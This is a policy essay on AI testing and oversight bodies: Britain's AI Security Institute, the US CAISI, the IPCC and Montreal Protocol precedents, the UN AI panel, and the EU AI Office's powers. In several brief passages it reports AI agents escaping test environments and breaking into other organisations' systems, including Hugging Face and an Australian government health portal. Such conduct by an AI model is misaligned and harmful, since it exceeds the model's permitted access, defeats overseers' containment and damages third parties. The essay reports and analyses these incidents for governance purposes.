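Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it a week later at the Bletchley Park summit. It grew out of a taskforce he had set up that spring with £100 million. Legally it was just part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

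In the speech announcing the institute, Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. AISI can't compel anyone because it has no statute, but Sunak didn't need one because he did not yet want to compel anyone.

The Commerce Department announced the American institute two days after President Biden signed the October 2023 executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards.

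Biden's order also contained a binding measure, which used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order, including its testing and reporting requirements (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*), in January 2025. The institute remained, though MeriTalk notes that its name and mission changed. The advisory body thus outlasted a binding duty from the same week, perhaps because the institute cost little and companies could use its work.

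Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 without asking their legislatures. In February Kyle (2025), then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, leaving bias and freedom of speech to others. In the same letter, he gave it a new team on criminal misuse and told it to test models from anywhere. The US Commerce Department renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year, as Nextgov reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

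British ministers have come close to promising a statute several times. Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that pledged binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and that November Kyle said he would turn their voluntary agreements into legal duties. But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark did not say yes or no, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

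The present AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in autumn 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners usually have to sue. Copyright law also gives nobody the right to test a model trained abroad. Before the end of October, the government had tabled its clause on inspecting and testing AI companies' systems.

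### How voluntary access works

Voluntary access is a developer's agreement, which it may withdraw, to let a public body test its models. The details differ between companies, but a typical test goes roughly like this:

1. The company and the institute sign an agreement. The US institute signed its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering major new models before and after their public release.
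2. The company lets testers use a model, often shortly before release. They normally reach it through the company's own computers and do not receive the weights. The company may also supply a version with fewer safeguards, or confidential details of how the safeguards work.
3. The testers measure what the model can do in fields such as hacking and biology, and try to get past its safeguards.
4. They report privately to the company, so that it can repair flaws before criminals learn of them. They may later publish a summary that leaves out the dangerous details.
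5. The company decides what to repair and when to release the model.

If testers object to a release, they can publish their concerns, and ministers can pressure the company. But the company can still release the model immediately and decline to share its next one with the testers.

At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers accepted the idea of government testing, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute (AISI) access to their models before release. Access later improved, and by 2026 ministers could claim that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they released their models.

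The clearest results concern security flaws. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said AISI's testers had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards.

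Testing also helped the British government warn businesses. In April 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's first Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before. Ministers cited this finding in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders about their defences. The letter also gave AISI's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

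AISI has also published findings that a developer might prefer to keep quiet. It described "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, a later model, after Anthropic admitted that its agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. This is some evidence against the worry that testers who depend on developers' goodwill will keep silent, though Anthropic had already disclosed the worst of the behaviour.

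The institute did not need to overrule a company in any of these cases. OpenAI had good reason to want its product repaired, and business leaders needed only a warning. The results are weak evidence of what would happen if the right response to a test were to delay a profitable model for six months.

### How Britain lost access in September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. AISI was not among the model's testers. In June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to see Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that AISI had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

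AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to MPs. He said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and credited its "trusted relationships" with developers.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If so, US officials had presumably finished reviewing Astra before AISI tested it.

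The official also gave a defensible reason for the policy. A model that is very good at finding software weaknesses may find them in American government systems, and the White House wanted those systems secured before sharing the model with partners. The timing fits this account, because Australia had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

The White House was only making a request, but the companies knew that it could do more. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which essentially barred foreign users from both. Unlike AISI, officials had a statute to rely on, because Congress has long delegated power over exports to the executive.

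Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models. The announcement therefore doesn't establish that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

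Narayan was cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Seventeen days matter because new frontier models now appear every few weeks and a test is most useful before the release.

A British statute might not have solved this problem. Parliament can forbid a company to sell an untested model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Ministers would have had to threaten Anthropic's other British business to obtain the model, and the American government could still have forbidden the company to comply.

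AISI's international standing hasn't given it much more power either. Since December 2025 it has coordinated a network of public testing bodies from ten countries, including the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The members work together on the science of testing, but they have not given each other a right to test the models their companies build.

### The American order and the White House accord

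The White House set out its own arrangements for testing in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, published in the Federal Register. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could also help officials choose those partners.

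The order includes no procedure for cases where the NSA dislikes what it finds. Officials can ask the developer to wait, but because of the clause against mandatory licensing, they cannot cite the order as authority to require it. The order does not mention CAISI. The NSA leads instead, and the commerce secretary must be consulted through the director of NIST. An agency that exists only because a department wanted it can easily lose its central role.

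Companies nevertheless bargained hard over the terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, compares the signed order with a May draft that allowed up to 90 days of access, although some industry officials had wanted 14. Tech Policy Press reports that Trump abruptly postponed the May draft after the White House had invited leading AI executives. The bargaining over the length of the review suggests that companies did not think they could comfortably refuse it.

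The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), thinks the order builds significant machinery even though it is voluntary in form. If Congress later made reviews compulsory, the NSA would already have tests, cleared staff and some experience. Critics wanted compulsory reviews immediately. Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's recognition of the threat but complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

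On 29 September, five days after the news about British testing, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The six companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

An accord like this can still have some legal effect, because US consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public. A signatory that falsely advertised its compliance might face legal action, though it could avoid that by openly withdrawing. The auditor's findings under the accord have much the same weakness as AISI's, because the company decides what to do about them.

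### What a statute would give CAISI

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write CAISI into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The stated purpose of the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is to keep the United States ahead in the research, development and evaluation of AI systems.

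That purpose gives CAISI a permanent role in research and testing but does not require any power over developers. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the committee debated money and staff, not power over developers. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

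The bill would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing or renaming CAISI on their own, but it only authorises spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year. The Office of Technology Assessment also had a statute, and Congress closed it by cutting off its funds. The unanimous vote suggests that legislators of both parties will readily make an advisory body permanent, but it is weak evidence about whether they would give it binding powers.

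Obernolte has also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report accidents to CAISI. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by CAISI. The penalty would be $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

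Under the draft, CAISI's guidance to developers would remain voluntary, but CAISI would gain binding power over the auditors. This would be a real increase in its power, because a developer could no longer choose an auditor that CAISI had refused to license. The companies would still not need CAISI's permission to release a model, but they objected to the audits and the sharing of data. In return, the draft offers them a three-year block on many state AI laws, which they want.

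### Whether voluntary status is worth keeping

Supporters of the institutes have good reasons for keeping them voluntary, and the best documented is speed. Sunak had a working institute within days of announcing it, while Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules had still not become law in November 2026. If Britain had waited for a statute, nobody in its government could have tested Mythos in April 2026.

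But this only justifies starting without a statute. President Kennedy created the Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, by executive order in March 1961, and Congress gave it a statute within seven months. AISI is three years old and still has none. The longer it works acceptably without a law, the less urgently ministers need one. September's trouble may have strengthened the case for legislation more than the institute's successes did.

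Another argument against a statute is that it can get in the way of recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing excellent technical people into government for less than companies would pay them, and other national institutes now use Inspect, its free testing software. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" at CAISI. He proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too. Still, legislators could write generous hiring rules, and a legal right to test advanced models would hardly put off people who join AISI to work on them.

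Aviation offers some evidence that companies would be less candid with a body that could punish them. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could take away their licences. The following year the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which had no power to punish them and removed names from the reports. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

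This supports keeping testers separate from enforcers, but not doing without an enforcer. The aviation regulator also promised to waive some penalties for people who reported promptly, which mattered to pilots only because the regulator could otherwise impose those penalties. AISI has no regulator behind it that could reward candour in the same way.

Legal authority does not always make companies secretive, either. American bank examiners have a right to see a bank's records and keep most of what they learn confidential. Banks complain about the examiners but cannot end an examination whose results they dislike. Companies might, however, give an AI examiner only what the law required, whereas some now volunteer versions of their models with the safeguards removed. A statute would have to require that access explicitly, and a developer's lawyers would probably contest the wording.

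Trust has also not made AISI especially accountable to Parliament. In September 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained that AISI had left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). His committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry on AI. Parliament could require AISI by statute to report and give evidence, even without giving it any power over companies.

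## Assessment bodies that governments share: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

British ministers who wanted binding powers for AISI could ask Parliament for a statute, which would bind companies in Britain whether or not they agreed. The founders of an international body have no world legislature to ask, and a treaty generally binds only the states that consent to it.

Suppose ten governments are designing a body to oversee a dangerous technology. Seven would let its inspectors into their companies, two would agree only to report accidents, and one would accept only a panel of scientists. If all ten must agree, they will create a panel of scientists. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". The other nine could go ahead without the tenth, but they would achieve little if the tenth had most of the technology. In 2025 the United States had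 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, according to a UN report quoted in *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* (The Indian Express).

A disaster can make governments more willing to accept binding international rules, but such rules still require their consent. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had agreed on a treaty that requires states to notify others of such accidents, but no international body gained the power to license or close a reactor. State sovereignty therefore tends to keep international bodies weak both before and after disasters, so the IPCC's weakness is poor evidence that timing matters.

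### Why governments joined the climate panel

In 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. They attended as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped negotiate a framework treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate.

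Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes two responses. In one, Tolba's agency set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986 with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientists. Each body named two of the group's six members. The group was independent of governments, but it had no budget and no duty to report to them. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". It last met in 1990.

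The other response began in Washington, after Tolba wrote to the secretary of state to urge action. US agencies disagreed about what to do. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

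The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which gave the White House time and supporters of a treaty a process that might lead to one. The WMO took up the proposal in mid-1987, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first session in November 1988. By Agrawala's dates, work on the panel began before the American heatwave of summer 1988 made climate change front-page news, so the heatwave did not cause the panel's creation.

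The IPCC's members are states, which nominate scientists to write its reports. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* notes that governments had never been so closely involved in a large scientific assessment. Some scholars think governments wanted control. According to the summary in Hughes's *Governments*, the political scientist Peter Haas considers the IPCC an attempt to rein in scientists who had pushed climate change up the political agenda too quickly. US officials chaired the IPCC's first working group on responses to climate change and reportedly used the position to argue that further action was not urgent.

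Others think governments' participation gave the findings authority. Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks on the climate treaty that governments signed in 1992, said the panel had educated government officials and made them more willing to negotiate.

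The American compromise supports both readings, because some agencies wanted delay and others wanted a treaty. Ripert's testimony is good evidence that participation helped, though nobody knows how a well-funded independent group would have done. The 1992 treaty also set no binding limits on any country's emissions.

The IPCC originally had a wider remit. Hughes notes in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* that the UN General Assembly asked it in 1988 for recommendations, including elements of a possible treaty. Several developing countries were wary of working out climate policy in a body where participants from richer countries outnumbered theirs. In 1990 the General Assembly gave the negotiations to a separate committee, and the IPCC's role narrowed from making recommendations to studying climate change.

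### Approving a summary line by line

The IPCC (1998) adopted the principle that its reports should be "neutral with respect to policy". The IPCC (2010) later promised information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". For example, it can estimate how much warming a given level of emissions would cause, but it may not tell governments what level to choose.

People disagree about where description ends and prescription begins. IPCC authors drew a "burning embers" diagram, which used deeper colours to show that various kinds of harm became more likely as temperatures rose. Mahony reports in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that a US government reviewer thought the diagram came too close to telling governments how much warming was dangerous, while other reviewers thought it understated the danger.

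Governments have the most control over the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how delegates spend about a week going through it line by line. They propose changes, and the authors judge whether each one is consistent with the full report. If delegates still disagree, they continue in a smaller group. If that fails, they can record the disagreement or delete the passage. Governments accept the full chapters without line-by-line discussion, according to an IPCC factsheet (2024).

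In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve a summary on ways to limit climate change. The draft included graphs of emissions from countries sorted into four income groups. According to IISD's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), some developing countries objected to the categories. Opponents also warned that policymakers would use the summary in negotiations on a new climate agreement. The authors replied that income determined emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed.

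A smaller group argued about the graphs for three days. The authors offered to remove the word "income" from everything except a footnote, but several countries rejected that too. Delegates finally deleted three graphs based on income and one based on regions, along with the related text. They also removed references to the chapters that contained the income data.

The section on international cooperation fared no better. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to draft it, described what happened in a letter to the meeting's chairs. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) says that a group of delegates had two hours late on a Friday night to agree on the text, and that they cut almost 75% of it. Many were climate negotiators who would not approve statements that might weaken their countries' positions, and one country's objection could hold up the whole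 summary.

Stavins was defending his own work, but IISD's record of the income dispute supports his complaint. He also stressed that governments had left the chapters and the longer technical summary untouched. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) reports that the summaries in recent assessments grew by 17 to 53% during government review and approval.

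In return for this control, governments are supposed to stop disputing the approved findings in other negotiations, but they do not always do so. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that it did not endorse all the findings. Later that year it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report.

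National courts have sometimes given IPCC findings more force than diplomats intended. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges based this duty on human-rights law and used IPCC findings to help decide how large the cut had to be.

### How the ozone treaty turns advice into limits

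The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, connects expert advice to law more directly. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the technical alternatives at least every four years. The panels only advise, but member governments can then tighten the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's list, through a step called an adjustment.

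Governments must first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, so long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The tighter limit normally takes effect six months after governments receive formal notice, and it binds every member without ratification, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical to the list is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

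The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. In 1990 governments agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. In practice they have agreed on adjustments by consensus, but a government has less to gain from holding out when it knows the others can outvote it.

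This procedure is compatible with sovereignty because each state agreed to it when joining. States also knew roughly what they were risking, because an adjustment can affect only the listed chemicals and a state can leave the treaty after giving notice.

Governments accepted this for ozone and refused it for climate because of politics rather than better science. Agrawala thinks in 1985, when governments signed the first ozone treaty, the evidence on climate change was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone. But influential governments already supported an ozone treaty, and CFCs were a small industry compared with energy, which every economy depends on. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986 and was working on substitutes.

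Officials could also count the tonnes of each chemical that a country made, imported and exported. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join expensive. From 1990, richer countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones comply.

The Montreal Protocol is hard to classify by timing. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but researchers had not yet settled its cause when governments signed the protocol in September 1987. Governments accepted binding limits after an alarming discovery but before anyone could identify victims. The protocol is the best evidence that states can agree to bind themselves without waiting for a disaster.

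### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its mandate is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI and to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" annual report. That wording closely follows the IPCC's, but governments do not approve the panel's text line by line.

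The UN panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The UN secretary-general proposed them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, where most frontier models come from, voted against, even though the panel can only write reports. Its delegate objected that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role.

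The UN panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), and published a preliminary report on 1 July. It plans a fuller report for 2027. The IPCC takes five to eight years to complete a full assessment, and findings about particular AI models would be useless by then. The AI panel probably worked faster partly because governments did not have to approve its report, though the report was also much shorter.

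The UN panel's preliminary report covers seven areas, ranging from AI science to child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes what the panel calls an evidence challenge, in which governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. This is essentially the Collingridge dilemma. The panel also warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

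The UN panel on AI found that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The panel has the same problem, because it has no right to demand more data. It also doesn't test models itself, so it relies on companies, academics and national institutes such as AISI, and has no remedy when a developer turns those testers away.

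Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned that report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and AISI provides its secretariat. About 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominated advisers who comment on drafts. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers benefits, development and culture.

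| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the text | What can follow from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments nominate them, and elected scientists select them | Governments, for the summary | Treaty talks |
| Montreal Protocol panels | Co-chairs whom governments appoint | The experts | A binding vote on tighter limits |
| UN panel on AI | The secretary-general proposes, and the General Assembly appoints | The experts | Discussion at a UN meeting |
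| International AI Safety Report | The chair and his team, with advisers from governments | The chair and the writers | Whatever individual governments decide |

Governments have agreed to discuss the UN panel's work at a regular UN meeting, which gives the panel an institutional advantage over the International AI Safety Report. They held the first of these meetings, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* says the panel's preliminary report was to be the scientific foundation for the talks. But the Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules either.

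Both reports are probably most useful to governments that have no AI institute of their own. NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* describes the UN panel's finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Legislators can cite either report as the reason for a bill, and lawyers could use one to argue that a company should have known about a danger. Diplomats negotiating a treaty could start from the same account of the evidence, although governments can more easily disown a text they never approved.

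Neither body can make a developer submit a model for testing or delay its release. The EU's AI Office can act on alerts from an expert panel, but these two bodies advise no regulator with powers over companies. There is also no global AI treaty whose limits governments could tighten when the experts report a new danger. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said "What we do with it is now up to all of us" when he launched the preliminary report, as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

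Governments that wanted an AI version of the Montreal procedure would first have to ratify a treaty listing what it restricts. They could count advanced chips roughly as they count tonnes of CFCs, but they cannot yet measure dangerous capabilities as reliably. They would also need the United States to join, or a penalty for staying out as strong as the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on CFC trade with non-members.

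## How the European Union gave its AI regulator binding powers

The members of the European Union agreed to be bound by majority votes decades before they regulated AI. Since the Single European Act took effect in 1987, a large majority of governments has been able to pass binding laws for the common market over the objections of the rest. In 2024, the governments and the European Parliament used a later version of this procedure to pass the AI Act, which lets officials in Brussels demand information from AI developers, fine them and order their models off the European market.

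### How the Act passed

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, when she was asking the European Parliament to elect her president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021.

Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, though members of the Parliament can ask it for a bill. AI regulation therefore had a sponsor with permanent staff and did not need a campaigner like Ralph Nader to take it up. The proposal could also stay under debate for three years, whereas an American bill expires when the two-year Congress ends.

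The Commission had an institutional reason to prefer a law to a research institute. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued that this pushes the Commission towards regulation, because companies and national governments pay most of its cost. The Commission also writes market rules routinely, whereas for British ministers in 2023 an institute was the quick option.

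The EU also had a legal basis that did not depend on proving AI dangerous. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows laws that harmonise national rules for the single market. The Commission argued that some governments were already considering their own AI rules, so a product lawful in one country might be unlawful in another. The EU's Court of Justice enforces limits on this power. In 2000 it struck down a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because forbidding adverts on parasols and ashtrays did not make trade easier. But it accepts laws to prevent future trade barriers if those barriers are likely. The Commission therefore had to anticipate conflicting national laws, which are much easier to predict than an AI accident.

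Officials modelled the proposal's content on product-safety law. Manufacturers of toys, lifts and machinery must assess their products, keep a technical file and attach a CE mark before selling them in Europe. National inspectors can order unsafe goods off the market. The proposal extended this system to "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives welfare benefits. The Act states general requirements and leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies, so legislators did not have to choose exact tests in 2021.

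Data protection law was another precedent. The General Data Protection Regulation has applied since 2018 to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, and most large American companies stayed in the EU market. In March 2023, before the AI Act existed, Italy's data-protection authority used the regulation to issue a binding order that OpenAI stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month.

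The hardest fight was over general-purpose models, the versatile systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for them. The Parliament added some in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict duties. The three countries had almost half the EU's population, but blocking a law takes at least four governments. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties, and companies could show they had met them by following a voluntary code of practice. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and it entered into force that August.

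### Precaution and the single market

EU courts have extended the precautionary principle from environmental policy to health. In 2002 the EU's lower court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, although scientists had not proved that its use on farms made human infections harder to treat. The judges still required a scientific assessment, and said that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough. The principle therefore helps the EU defend an early law in court, but it does not oblige anyone to pass one.

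The EU chose binding law over advice because it wanted a single market, and an advisory body could not have stopped 27 parliaments from passing conflicting rules. That goal does not explain why the EU's rules are demanding, since lighter rules could also have served it. The draft American bill by Obernolte and Trahan, for example, would create a more uniform market by blocking many state laws and replacing them with lighter duties.

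Precaution better explains the Act's rules for the most capable models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, even if their models have never hurt anyone. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Britain is a rough comparison. After leaving the EU, it kept much of the same product-safety and data-protection law, but it no longer had 27 markets to harmonise or a Commission to propose rules. In 2023 it set up a research institute rather than a regulator with binding powers, which suggests that having those laws as templates was not enough to produce one. But this is only one case, and Sunak's government was also trying to make Britain more attractive to AI companies than the EU.

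### From a question to a fine

The Commission set up its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, much as British ministers had set up AISI. The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. What distinguishes it from AISI is that a statute followed within months. The Act gives the Commission these powers over providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office carries out the work:

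1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires, and anything else it needs to check compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the company's interface or to the source code.
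3. **Require changes (Article 93).** The Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can also require measures to reduce that risk.
4. **Restrict or remove the model (Article 93).** It can require the provider to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

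Once a company's turnover passes €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing information or access, without going through every step of the process. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

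The AI Office can stop and punish developers, but it cannot license their models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, but needs no permission to release it. If the Office objects, it has to investigate while people are already using the model.

### How advisers can set the process going

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk group. A simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

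The Commission "may" then use its powers, so the panel cannot force it to act. But an alert gives the AI Office a ground for evaluating a model even when the company's paperwork is complete. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information the panel needs for its work. Yoshua Bengio sits on this panel and co-chairs the UN's, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In his UN role, by contrast, he depends on what companies choose to disclose.

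So far the panel has had influence through less formal means. In November 2026 the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported that members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it mentioned no qualified alert. Officials who are already investigating have little need for an alert. One would matter more if they were reluctant to start, because ignoring 31 experts would be hard to explain.

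### The first four months

Companies' duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned security and outside testing, and others copyright and training data. The Office titled the requests "Simple request for information", but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding.

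By then the AI Office had a serious case to investigate. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and Anthropic had later admitted to the break-ins by its own agents. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) describes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

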